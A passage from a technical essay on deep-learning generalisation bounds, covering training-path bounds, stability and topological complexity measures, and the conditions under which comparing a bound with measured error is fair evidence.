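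Exactly one function in that subspace will usually fit the sample, whatever the true function is. If the true function lies in the subspace, the algorithm finds it and has no error. Otherwise its error is 10/11, or about 91%. The sample looks the same in both cases, so even someone who knows the algorithm completely can't tell whether it has succeeded. For any estimate of the error, there is a source on which the estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points with a probability of about 40%.

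Whether an algorithm has a tight bound depends on how much its population error can still vary once we know the sample. If we assign probabilities to the possible sources, the best estimate of the error is its average given the sample, and the mean squared error of that estimate is the remaining variance. If errors of 0 and 91% are equally likely, the remaining standard deviation is 45.5 points. The remaining standard deviation is small for an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same predictor, because the training error is already a good estimate. An algorithm that learns nothing can therefore have a tight bound for every source, and getting one becomes difficult when the algorithm favours some solutions over others that fit equally well.

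Nagarajan and Kolter's results concern only uniform convergence, whereas these apply to any kind of bound, including PAC-Bayes, compression and stability bounds. They don't apply to a held-out certificate, because held-out examples are extra data. Nor do they prove that a particular bound is loose for a particular network on real images or text. Gastpar and colleagues point out that some networks can learn functions like those in their example with SGD, but such sources may well be rare in natural data. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover.

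They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for the overparameterised setting either name the data sources on which it is meant to be tight or state an assumption about the algorithm that rules out cases like these. A compression bound does the first through its code, since it will be tight only on sources where training finds models with short descriptions in that code. So far, the only way to identify such a source is to train a model on it and measure the code length.

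## What does a worst case over the path of training add?

Training reaches θ̂ through thousands of parameter settings, one after each update. A bound can take its supremum over just these settings, a set far smaller than Θ that leaves out the bad solutions the run never came near. The set includes more than θ̂, so the guarantee still holds if someone stops training somewhat earlier or later. Researchers usually use only the late part of the path, for example the 5,000 updates after the network fits its training data.

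### A finite set that the data chose

For 5,000 candidates and 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound allows a gap of only 1.1 percentage points at δ = 0.05. But the bound holds only for candidates fixed before the sample is drawn, and the path of training depends on the sample. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, every setting late in the path has a gap of about 90 points, far more than the 1.1 points the bound would allow.

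The finite-class bound would be valid for a path that came from somebody else's training sample, because that path is a fixed list as far as our sample is concerned. So we need to know how much a sample's own path differs from an unrelated one. The total mutual information, I∞, measures this. Take any event that involves a sample and a path, such as "some setting on this path has a gap above 5 points on this sample". Compare its probability for a sample and its own path with its probability for a sample and an unrelated path. I∞ is the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all events. For a path of T settings, the argument then takes three steps:

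1. With an unrelated path, the finite-class bound fails with probability at most δ′.
2. With the sample's own path, the same failure is at most e^(I∞) times as likely.
3. Setting δ′ = δ·e^(−I∞) brings the probability of failure back to at most δ, and ln(1/δ′) = I∞ + ln(1/δ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap on the path is at most

√( (ln T + I∞ + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Leroux and colleagues show that almost all bounds for data-dependent sets follow one template, of which this is a simple case. Leaving out constants, it is

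√( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

If training ignored the data, I∞ would be zero and the bound would still be 1.1 points. For the random labels, the bound can hold only if I∞ is at least about 81,000, almost 10,000 times ln 5,000.

Nobody knows I∞ for an ordinary network trained on real labels. It is at least as large as the average mutual information I, and it can be infinite. It is also harder to compute than I, because it involves whole paths, each with thousands of points in millions of dimensions. Leroux and colleagues note that theorists can bound I∞ for Langevin dynamics, an idealised form of training in continuous time with random noise added throughout. They know of no usable bound for SGD or for Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight.

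### Measuring the complexity of a path

The ln T term comes from treating all the visited settings as unrelated, although consecutive ones are nearly the same. Researchers have therefore tried several measures of how much of the parameter space a path covers.

The covering number of the path is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it, as in the covering nets for infinite families. If the parameters stay near one point during training, a few balls are enough.

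The fractal dimension describes how fast this number grows as the balls shrink. Halving the radius doubles the number of balls for a smooth curve, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for a filled square, which has dimension 2. A jagged path can fall in between. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) reviews several versions of fractal dimension that mathematicians introduced because the original, the Hausdorff dimension, is hard to compute. But a real training run visits finitely many points. Once the balls are small enough, each point has its own ball and the number stops growing, so the dimension is zero. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) proposes using two other quantities that make sense for finite paths.

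One is tree length, the smallest total length of straight edges that connect all the visited points. Points that cluster together add little to it. The tree length also limits the covering number, because a tree connecting N points that are all at least r apart must have a total length of at least (N − 1)r/2. The bound therefore replaces ln T with the logarithm of a product, the tree length times a factor that grows like √n.

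The other quantity is magnitude, which acts as an effective number of distinct points. Give each point b a weight v(b) such that, for every point a on the path,

Σ_b exp(−s · distance(a, b)) · v(b) = 1,

and add up the weights. The scale s determines how far apart two points must be to count as different. For two points at distance d, the magnitude is 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is 1.05 when sd = 0.1 and 1.99 when sd = 5. The bound uses positive magnitude, which adds up only the positive weights.

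Andreeva and colleagues tested these measures on networks that already fitted their training data. They continued training with 36 combinations of step size and batch size, for 5,000 updates each, and checked whether each measure ranked the runs in the same order as the gap. They scored the agreement with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a vision transformer (an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR10, with distances based on the training losses, the coefficient was 0.86 for tree length, 0.85 for positive magnitude and 0.61 for a fractal dimension. When only the batch size varied, the fractal dimension ranked the runs largely in the wrong order, with a coefficient of −0.67, compared with 0.67 for the other two measures.

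The ranking may not carry over to other networks. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 12,960 weights on MNIST and found that fractal dimensions did not track the gap and tree length tracked it only weakly. They proposed a sharpness dimension, which depends on how much one update stretches or shrinks small differences between parameter settings. For example, if the logarithms of the stretching factors, from largest to smallest, are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4, the first three add up to 0.2 and including the fourth makes the sum negative. The dimension is then 3 plus 0.2/0.4, or 3.5. This dimension correlated most strongly with the gap in the small network, although their main bound still includes I∞.

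These correlations are evidence only about the complexity term. For a path of 5,000 settings, that term need never exceed ln 5,000, about 8.5, whatever the path's shape. Even if I∞ were zero, a perfect measure of complexity could lower the bound only from 1.1 points to about 0.5. Whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on I∞, which Andreeva and colleagues acknowledge they cannot compute.

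### All the paths that training could have taken

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, removed the information term by taking the union of the paths over every possible training sample. This union does not depend on the data, so an ordinary Rademacher bound applies. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the largest difference between test and training loss was 0.25, and their estimate of the bound was 0.33. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.5 and 0.6.

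These estimates are close, but they depend on strong assumptions. Tan and colleagues model training as a continuous random motion and use the dimension of its noise, which they estimate at about 3 for a small ResNet. They also assume that the data source has only countably many possible examples, because the Hausdorff dimension of a countable union of sets is the largest of their dimensions. But a union with a small dimension can still take an enormous number of balls to cover. If 10^1000 paths of dimension 3 lie far apart, their union has dimension 3, yet covering it takes at least 10^1000 balls.

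The theorem's constant c accounts for the number of balls at coarse scales. Tan and colleagues leave c out of the estimate, treating it as an artefact of the proof. This seems to me the wrong term to drop, because the number of separate paths enters the bound through c. The union also contains all the algorithm's possible outputs. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, those outputs alone have a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, so a valid bound of this kind would be vacuous there.

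### Stability of the whole path

Another way to remove the information term is to require that the path as a whole changes little when a few training examples change. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) call this random set stability in a separate paper, *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. Suppose we train twice with the same random choices, on two samples that differ in J examples, and pick a setting on the first path, such as the one with the largest gap. The algorithm is stable with parameter β if the second path always contains a matching setting whose loss on any given example differs by at most βJ, on average over the algorithm's randomness. The matching setting may come from a different step of training.

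For any J that divides n, this gives

expected largest gap on the path ≤ 2·(Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples) + 2Jβ.

The proof shows where the two terms come from.

1. Split the sample into groups of J examples. For each group, replace its examples with fresh ones and train again. The new path has not seen the original group.
2. Replace the worst setting on the original path with its match on the new path. By stability, this changes its expected loss by at most Jβ on the group and by at most Jβ on new data, which costs 2Jβ in total.
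3. The group now consists of J examples that are independent of the new path, so the usual Rademacher argument limits the largest gap on them.

The bound connects two older kinds of guarantee. If the set contains only θ̂, its Rademacher complexity is zero, and J = 1 gives 2β, which is the stability bound for a single output up to a factor of 2. If the set is a fixed family that does not depend on the data, β is zero, and J = n gives the ordinary worst-case bound. For a path, a larger J reduces the complexity term like 1/√J but raises the stability term. At the best J, the bound is of order β^(1/3). If β shrinks like 1/n, a hundred times as much data makes the bound only 4.6 times smaller, whereas the usual 1/√n bound becomes 10 times smaller.

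Proving that β is small is hard. Tuci and colleagues show that β is at most the sum of the limits on how much each step's output can change. Suppose the losses are convex, no gradient is longer than 1, the step size is 0.01, and training takes 500 steps on 50,000 examples. The limit on β is then 0.05, which makes the bound vacuous for every J. Random labels also set a lower limit on β, as they do for the stability of a single output. If the last 500 settings of a run on random labels all have a gap of 90 points, β must be at least about 0.004.

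### The estimated bounds

Tuci and colleagues therefore estimated β by experiment. They took a vision transformer with 1.2 million parameters, for CIFAR-100 images, and GraphSAGE, a network for data in the form of graphs, for handwritten digits converted to graphs. After training each model, they trained it for another 500 steps on new data, then repeated this with 50 of the examples replaced and compared the two paths. To estimate the bound, they used Massart's lemma for the complexity term:

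2√(2 ln 500 / J) + 2Jβ.

The table gives the largest measured gap on the path and the estimated bound, in percentage points.

| Model | Step size | Batch size | β (× 10⁻⁴) | Largest gap | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 4.72 | 10.2 | 104.4 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 5.52 | 12.8 | 105.2 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 68.5 |
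| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 2.24 | 6.4 | 68.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 64 | 2.56 | 5.5 | 75.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 2.64 | 5.2 | 75.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 47.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 48.6 |

The estimates are about 8 to 15 times the measured gaps, and at the larger step size the transformer's bound is vacuous. Some of this looseness is avoidable. Tuci and colleagues choose J with a formula that raises ln T to the power −1/3, but minimising the bound gives +1/3, so their J is too small. The two vacuous figures come from J = 50, where the complexity term alone is almost 100 points. With J = 250 they fall to about 68 and 72. For the zero-one loss, subtracting 1/2 from every loss also halves the complexity term. With both changes, the transformer's 68.5 points become 33, between four and five times the measured gap.

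The estimates of β are a more serious problem, because they are optimistic. The definition limits the change in loss on every possible example, whereas the experiment averages the change over about 500 examples. Suppose that, for 10% of random seeds, replacing 50 training examples changes whether the network gets one borderline image right. Then β is at least 0.002, about nine times the estimate, and the improved figure of 33 points rises to about 70. The experiment also compares only a few pairs of samples, while the definition covers all pairs. The figures in the table are therefore estimates of a bound and guarantee nothing about these networks. Even with the true β, the theorem limits only the average, over samples and seeds, of the largest gap, so the gap in a particular run could be larger.

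For a particular run, testing all 500 settings on held-out data gives a much tighter guarantee over the same path. With 10,000 held-out images and δ = 0.05, the finite-class margin is 2.1 points for all 500 at once. If someone could prove that β is small for a training procedure, a stability bound would limit the expected gap before anyone ran the procedure, for any stopping rule within those 500 steps.

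## When is it enough to compare a bound with measured error qualitatively?

Theorems in papers on generalisation often bound the gap of the worst setting in a finite set, or in an infinite family that a net or a count of labellings reduces to a finite one. The accompanying experiments train a few networks and plot the error of θ̂ next to the bound. The two curves usually lie far apart, so the authors point out that they have the same shape. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard defence, which is that most bounds have poor constants or are meant to capture qualitative behaviour. Whether this defence works depends on what the bound is for and on whether the curves could have had different shapes.

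### What each outcome shows

Measured error will lie below any valid bound, even the trivial bound of 100%, so an error below a bound is no evidence that the bound is tight.

An error above the bound means either that the sample was one of the unlucky ones that δ allows for, or that an assumption is false. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the finite-class bound is 7.0 points at δ = 0.05 and 10.2 points at δ = one in a million, so a single gap of 11 points practically rules out bad luck. Ruling it out for a smaller excess takes repeated experiments. If a bound fails on 5% of samples, the chance of 10 or more failures in 100 independent repetitions is about 3%. Each repetition needs a fresh training sample, because changing only the seed would keep the same, possibly unlucky, sample. Once luck is ruled out, an assumption must be false. Perhaps the examples weren't independent, the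 new data came from another source, or the candidates weren't fixed in advance.

A matching trend is harder to interpret. We can see this by varying the number of examples for the earlier family, in which one classifier has a population error of 2% and the other 999 have 10%. All figures are in percentage points.

| Training examples | Bound for 1,000 candidates | Largest gap in the family | Typical size of θ̂'s gap |
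|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | about 3 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | about 1 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | about 0.3 | 0.04 |

Each column shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 from row to row, so the three curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. But θ̂'s gap does not depend on the other 999 classifiers. It is the sampling error of one classifier that the experimenter might as well have chosen in advance, and it would shrink like 1/√n in any family. The parallel curves therefore support the bound's dependence on n but do not test its ln|Θ| term. Varying the number of candidates does test that term. With 1,000 examples, the bound rises from 5.1 to 9.2 points as the number of candidates grows from 10 to a million, while θ̂'s gap stays at about 0.4.

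Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe a related mistake, which is to infer from a small measured gap that the family is simple. An upper bound shows only that a simple family has a small gap. They illustrate this with linear models that have more weights than there are training and test examples together. Adding to the weights a vector orthogonal to all of those inputs changes no prediction on them, so a model with low test error can have weights of arbitrarily large norm. They also note that the data source, the sample and θ̂ together determine the gap. Putting θ̂ in a larger family can raise a uniform bound but doesn't change θ̂'s gap.

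### Which purposes a trend can serve

Kawaguchi and colleagues list three practical roles for theory. It can guarantee a low population error, guarantee a small generalisation gap (either on the sample at hand or, for a fixed class of models, in the limit of more data), or provide insight that guides the search over model classes. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give seven desiderata. The predicted error should change in the right way with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimiser. It should also be close to the true error (or at least not vacuous), quick to compute, and rigorous. They argue that the importance of each depends on the use. Someone searching for an architecture cares most about how the error changes with architecture, and someone deciding whether to collect more data cares about how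 it changes with training set size.

Putting the two lists together shows where a qualitative comparison is the right kind of evidence.

| Purpose | What the bound has to get right | Is agreement in trend enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the error of a model in use | The value, with a valid proof | No |
| Guarantee a small gap on the present sample | The value, with a valid proof | No |
| Guarantee that the gap vanishes with more data | The limit, with a valid proof | No, but it shows whether the rate is realistic |
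| Choose an architecture or a training recipe | The ranking of the options, at low cost | Yes |
| Decide whether to collect more data | The rate in n for this data source | Yes, if a measured error sets the scale |

The two guarantees on the gap need separate rows because a bound can prove that the gap vanishes as n grows and still be useless for the given sample. The finite-class bound for the network with 75,958 binary weights is an example.

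*Basics of generalization theory* presents insight as the most hopeful role for the theory. Ebtekar and colleagues are less hopeful, because their "no free lunch" argument seems to show that the only thing theory can guarantee is a small generalisation gap, unless one assumes some structure in the data beforehand. This is a reason to treat a confirmed trend as a fact about the data sources in the experiment, since a trend that holds on images may not hold on text.

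### Bounds that grow with more data

Training set size ought to be the easiest factor to get right in a bound, since almost every bound divides by √n. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with fully connected networks five layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide. They ran SGD with a batch size of 1 and stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data met the same standard.

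The test error fell like n^−0.43. They compared this with two published bounds that use norms of the weights. Leaving out factors that don't depend on training, the bounds have the form

(product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance from the starting weights) / (margin × √n),

where a layer's spectral norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch an input, and each bound measures the distance relative to the spectral norms in its own way. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancels the division by √n. The distance from the starting weights also grew, at least as fast as n^0.4. As a result, both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, a hundred times as much data would make the test error about 7 times smaller and the bounds about 23 times larger.

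Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to remove the growth. Requiring a larger margin didn't work. With squared error as the loss, the distance from the starting weights still grew. The distance between two networks trained on independent samples from the same start also grew, so measuring from some better central point wouldn't help much. Larger batches did make the bounds behave better, so a test using only large batches could have produced a much more favourable plot.

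The theorems behind these bounds are still true, since a bound that grows is less useful but still valid. The explanation that failed was that training on real data keeps certain norms small and that small norms cause good generalisation.

Plain parameter-count bounds don't have this defect. For a network of depth d and width h, they are of order dh/√n, so their slope of −0.5 is close to the measured −0.43. On the trend in n alone, the crudest bound does better than the refined ones. But its slope would be the same for random labels, where the gap doesn't shrink like that. A fixed slope also can't account for Valle-Pérez and Louis's finding that measured error often follows a power law in n whose exponent depends mainly on the dataset, with slower improvement on harder data.

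### Ranking thousands of networks

Varying a single factor can give misleading results, so researchers have varied many at once. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven factors: batch size, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repetitions and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

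For each network they computed more than 40 complexity measures, some from bounds and some from experiments, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ. A measure with score τ ranks a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of networks correctly.

Depth affects the gap so strongly that a measure based only on depth, and otherwise random, gets τ = 0.362. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues also computed the coefficient within groups of networks that differ in only one factor, and averaged it over the seven factors. The depth-only measure then scores 0.11. The table shows some of their results, including three of the seven factors.

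| Measure | Depth | Learning rate | Dropout | All pairs | Average over the seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the start | 0.526 | −0.718 | −0.833 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.546 | 0.705 | −0.076 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
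| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error to 10%. The scaled version makes larger changes to larger weights.

The spectral-norm bound ranks only 23% of pairs correctly, and it is wrong on average for each of the seven factors. Reversing its ranking would predict the gap well, but the result would no longer be a bound. Scaled sharpness ranks 74% of pairs correctly. Its average score of 0.516 is close to the 0.487 scored by the true gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added. This makes it useful for comparing networks, although its success doesn't prove that flat solutions generalise because they are flat.

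Jiang and colleagues caution that a factor may change both the measure and the gap without the measure affecting the gap. More dropout, for example, usually shrinks the gap, and in their networks it was associated with larger norms. Adding the measure to the training objective is one way to test for a causal effect, but they explain that this can mislead, because the added term may make optimisation harder, or may have no effect if training already keeps the measure small.

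#### Averages and worst cases again

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging because they think a theory that explains generalisation should predict it in every setting it is meant to cover, and that an average hides the settings where the theory fails. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one factor (learning rate, depth, width, training set size or dataset), with 10 seeds for each setting, or 100 pairs of runs per pair of settings. For each of 24 measures, they recorded how often it predicted the wrong direction of change, then took the worst result over all pairs of settings. Over about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings where it was wrong every time.

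This is another supremum, taken over experimental settings instead of parameters, and it has a familiar weakness, which is that one odd setting can decide the result. Valle-Pérez and Louis think that the choice between average and worst-case performance has to depend on the application, which seems right. The breakdown by factor is more informative than the overall maximum:

- Most measures predicted the effect of more training data reliably. A few norm-based ones grew with n in some small networks, for example with two layers of width 8, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding. An average over all settings would have hidden this.
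- Every measure failed completely for some change in depth. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5.
- Width hardly affected the error, and only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings differed by more than the noise. Without a filter for noise, most comparisons between widths would have scored the measures on chance differences between seeds.

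The two studies also disagree about depth on CIFAR10. Jiang and colleagues found measures that did very well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later one didn't, and the ranges of the factors also differed. So a measured correlation depends partly on the collection of networks used.

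### When the measure changes and the network doesn't

One bound for a linear classifier that separates its training data with a margin is proportional to the length of the learned weight vector. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the classifier's error doesn't depend on this length. Multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times as large but changes none of the predictions. The length is informative only if the training algorithm sets it in its usual way.

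Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that ordinary changes to training have a similar effect. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as examples were added. With Adam at the same rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at a rate of 0.001, it started at 10⁵ to 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed across the three cases, so a researcher who tried only one could have reported either a good match with the error or none, depending on the recipe.

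The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted their training data. It slowly declined with SGD and rose with Adam, although the test error stayed on a similar scale.

Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, give a cleaner demonstration because the overall size of their weights can change without affecting the output. Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but their weights can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights gives the two networks different values, so it can't be measuring the cause of their identical error.

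One objection, which Zhang and Louis discuss, is that the optimiser influences which solution training finds, so a good measure ought to react to it. They agree when the predictions change, and object only to measures that change a lot while the error and the predictions stay the same. This seems a fair standard for explanations, but it is less relevant to a bound used as a guarantee, which remains valid when the weights grow and only gets looser.

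#### A trend with the right cause?

A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis tested a common PAC-Bayes measure on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. It hardly changed with the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for all three datasets, whose test errors differ widely.

They contrast this with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability that random parameters fit the training data, the same quantity that governs guess and check. The bound ranked the datasets correctly and tracked how fast the error fell with more data. Valle-Pérez and Louis had tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets and found that it got the effects of data, training set size and architecture about right. This is probably the best case for qualitative comparison, because the bound could have failed on any of those factors. But the bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit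 the training data, whereas the experiments measured trained networks. The probability is also estimated by treating the network as infinitely wide. The agreement suggests that data and architecture account for much of the error on these tasks. Since the bound ignores the optimiser, it can't explain differences that come from training.

Splitting a bound into its terms can show where a trend comes from. Zhang and Louis did this for the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As n grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the description length stayed almost flat. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the training error is large, so it measures the quality of the compression more than it explains why the original network generalises. This is a real problem for anyone who offers the bound as an explanation of the original network, which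 can have almost no training error. They also criticise the description length for staying flat instead of tracking the difficulty of learning. That seems too harsh, since a flat description length is what makes a compression bound tighten as n grows.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

These failures suggest when a plot of θ̂'s error against a worst-case bound is acceptable evidence:

- **The claim is about one dependence.** The authors claim that the gap falls with n, or doesn't grow with width, and do not infer from the plot that the bound is tight or that its proof identifies the cause.
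- **θ̂ belongs to the covered family.** If the bound covers a compressed copy, a perturbed network or a random draw, the experiment should measure that predictor, or the authors should measure the difference.
- **One factor varies, over a wide range and with several seeds.** The range has to be wide enough to change the error by more than the seeds do. The trend should also survive a change of optimiser or learning rate that leaves the error alone.
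- **A cruder bound would show something else.** A slope of −0.5 in n is no evidence for a refined bound, because parameter counting has the same slope.
- **No decision rests on the bound's value.** If someone will deploy a model because the bound is 5%, the bound has to be valid at 5%, and a matching curve doesn't help.

The condition about cruder bounds is easy to overlook, because authors naturally plot their own bound and leave out a simpler one that would look just as good.

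### A theorem about random solutions, tested on trained ones

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a student model that learns from a teacher's noiseless labels and can match the teacher's function exactly. Let D be the dimension of the student's parameter family and D₀ the dimension of the set of parameter settings that match the teacher. They prove that once the number of examples reaches D − D₀ + 1, a random interpolating solution has zero population error with probability one.

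The proof works by counting dimensions. Each training example adds an equation that the parameters must satisfy, which removes at least one dimension from the set of interpolating solutions that don't match the teacher. After D − D₀ + 1 examples, this set has a lower dimension than the set of solutions that do match, so it has no volume by comparison, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The theorem needs smooth activation functions such as tanh. It doesn't limit the supremum, since bad interpolating solutions may still exist, and it doesn't cover training algorithms that favour these solutions despite their zero volume.

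Yoshida and colleagues' first experiment used networks with linear neurons, for which they prove that the number of examples needed is at most the teacher's number of parameters plus one, whatever the student's size. Their teacher has 2 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 21 parameters, so the threshold is 22. The students have 2, 4 or 6 layers, with 10 neurons in each hidden layer. For each sample size, they used guess and check to produce 1,000 networks with training loss below 0.01. At every depth, the test loss was low with more than 22 examples.

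This comparison does well on most of the conditions. The sampled networks are close to what the theorem describes, and a cruder bound that counts the students' own parameters gives different thresholds of 42, 262 and 482. The result therefore supports the claim that depth doesn't raise the number of examples needed, though only for three depths. It doesn't support the number 22, because a line at 10 or 40 would have agreed with the plot equally well. A linear network with two inputs and one output can only compute a plane, which three numbers describe, so three noise-free examples in general position determine it. The general theorem gives 4 here, and the count for linear networks is looser because it includes only some of the settings that match the teacher.

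The second experiment used LeNet on MNIST, where guess and check takes too much compute. Yoshida and colleagues used 2,000 training runs with Adam in place of random draws. To estimate D₀, they treated 30,000 networks trained on all of MNIST as settings that match the teacher and estimated the dimension of the set they lie on. They also removed about 9% of the test images as ambiguous, to make the data more like that of a noise-free teacher. The test loss was again low beyond the estimated threshold.

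The evidence here is much weaker. Peleg and Hein found that random draws and SGD can differ by 13 points of test accuracy, so one can't assume that Adam draws at random. The dimension estimate is also uncertain, because an estimate from 30,000 points can't exceed 29,999, and an estimate of D₀ that is too low raises the threshold and makes the test easier to pass. Yoshida and colleagues report similar results from a gradient-free search on a small network that separates 0s from 1s, but that search accepts only steps that lower the training loss, so it doesn't draw at random either. The LeNet experiment confirms that trained networks generalise well on MNIST with enough data, but this was not in doubt, and a bound with a much higher threshold would have passed the same test.

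### Better tests when the conditions fail

If the family is small, one can measure the supremum directly. With 1,000 candidates and 100,000 held-out examples, all 1,000 estimates of population error are simultaneously accurate to within 0.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Subtracting each candidate's training error gives its gap. The largest gap then shows how loose the bound is, separately from how far the gap at θ̂ falls below the worst case. Repeating this with fresh training samples also shows how often the largest gap exceeds the bound, which is the frequency δ limits. Tuci and colleagues similarly compared like with like by measuring the largest gap along a training path.

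Random sampling can miss bad settings that enumeration would find. If one setting in a million is bad, 10,000 random draws will miss all the bad ones 99% of the time. Theisen and colleagues, for example, found their worst classifiers only by constructing them.

For a large family, the useful experiment is to search for members with a large generalisation gap. One way is to train on mislabelled examples along with the real ones, as Fan and colleagues did. The largest gap found is a lower bound on the supremum. A search that finds no large gap is weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor. If the theorem covers only weights up to a certain length, the search has to stay within that limit to test the theorem.

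The natural way to test whether a measure causes good generalisation is to change the measure without changing the network's predictions. Rescaling the weights of a network with normalisation layers takes seconds and doesn't require training a second network, and if it changes the measure, the measure fails as an explanation.

A held-out set gives a reliable error estimate, even after a very large search. By the finite-class bound, choosing among a billion models on 10,000 held-out examples requires a margin of only 3.4 percentage points at δ = 0.05. Kawaguchi and colleagues add a condition that is easy to break. The models may depend on the training data in any way, but if the search uses held-out results to decide what to try next, the count must include every model the search could have reached, not only those it tried.
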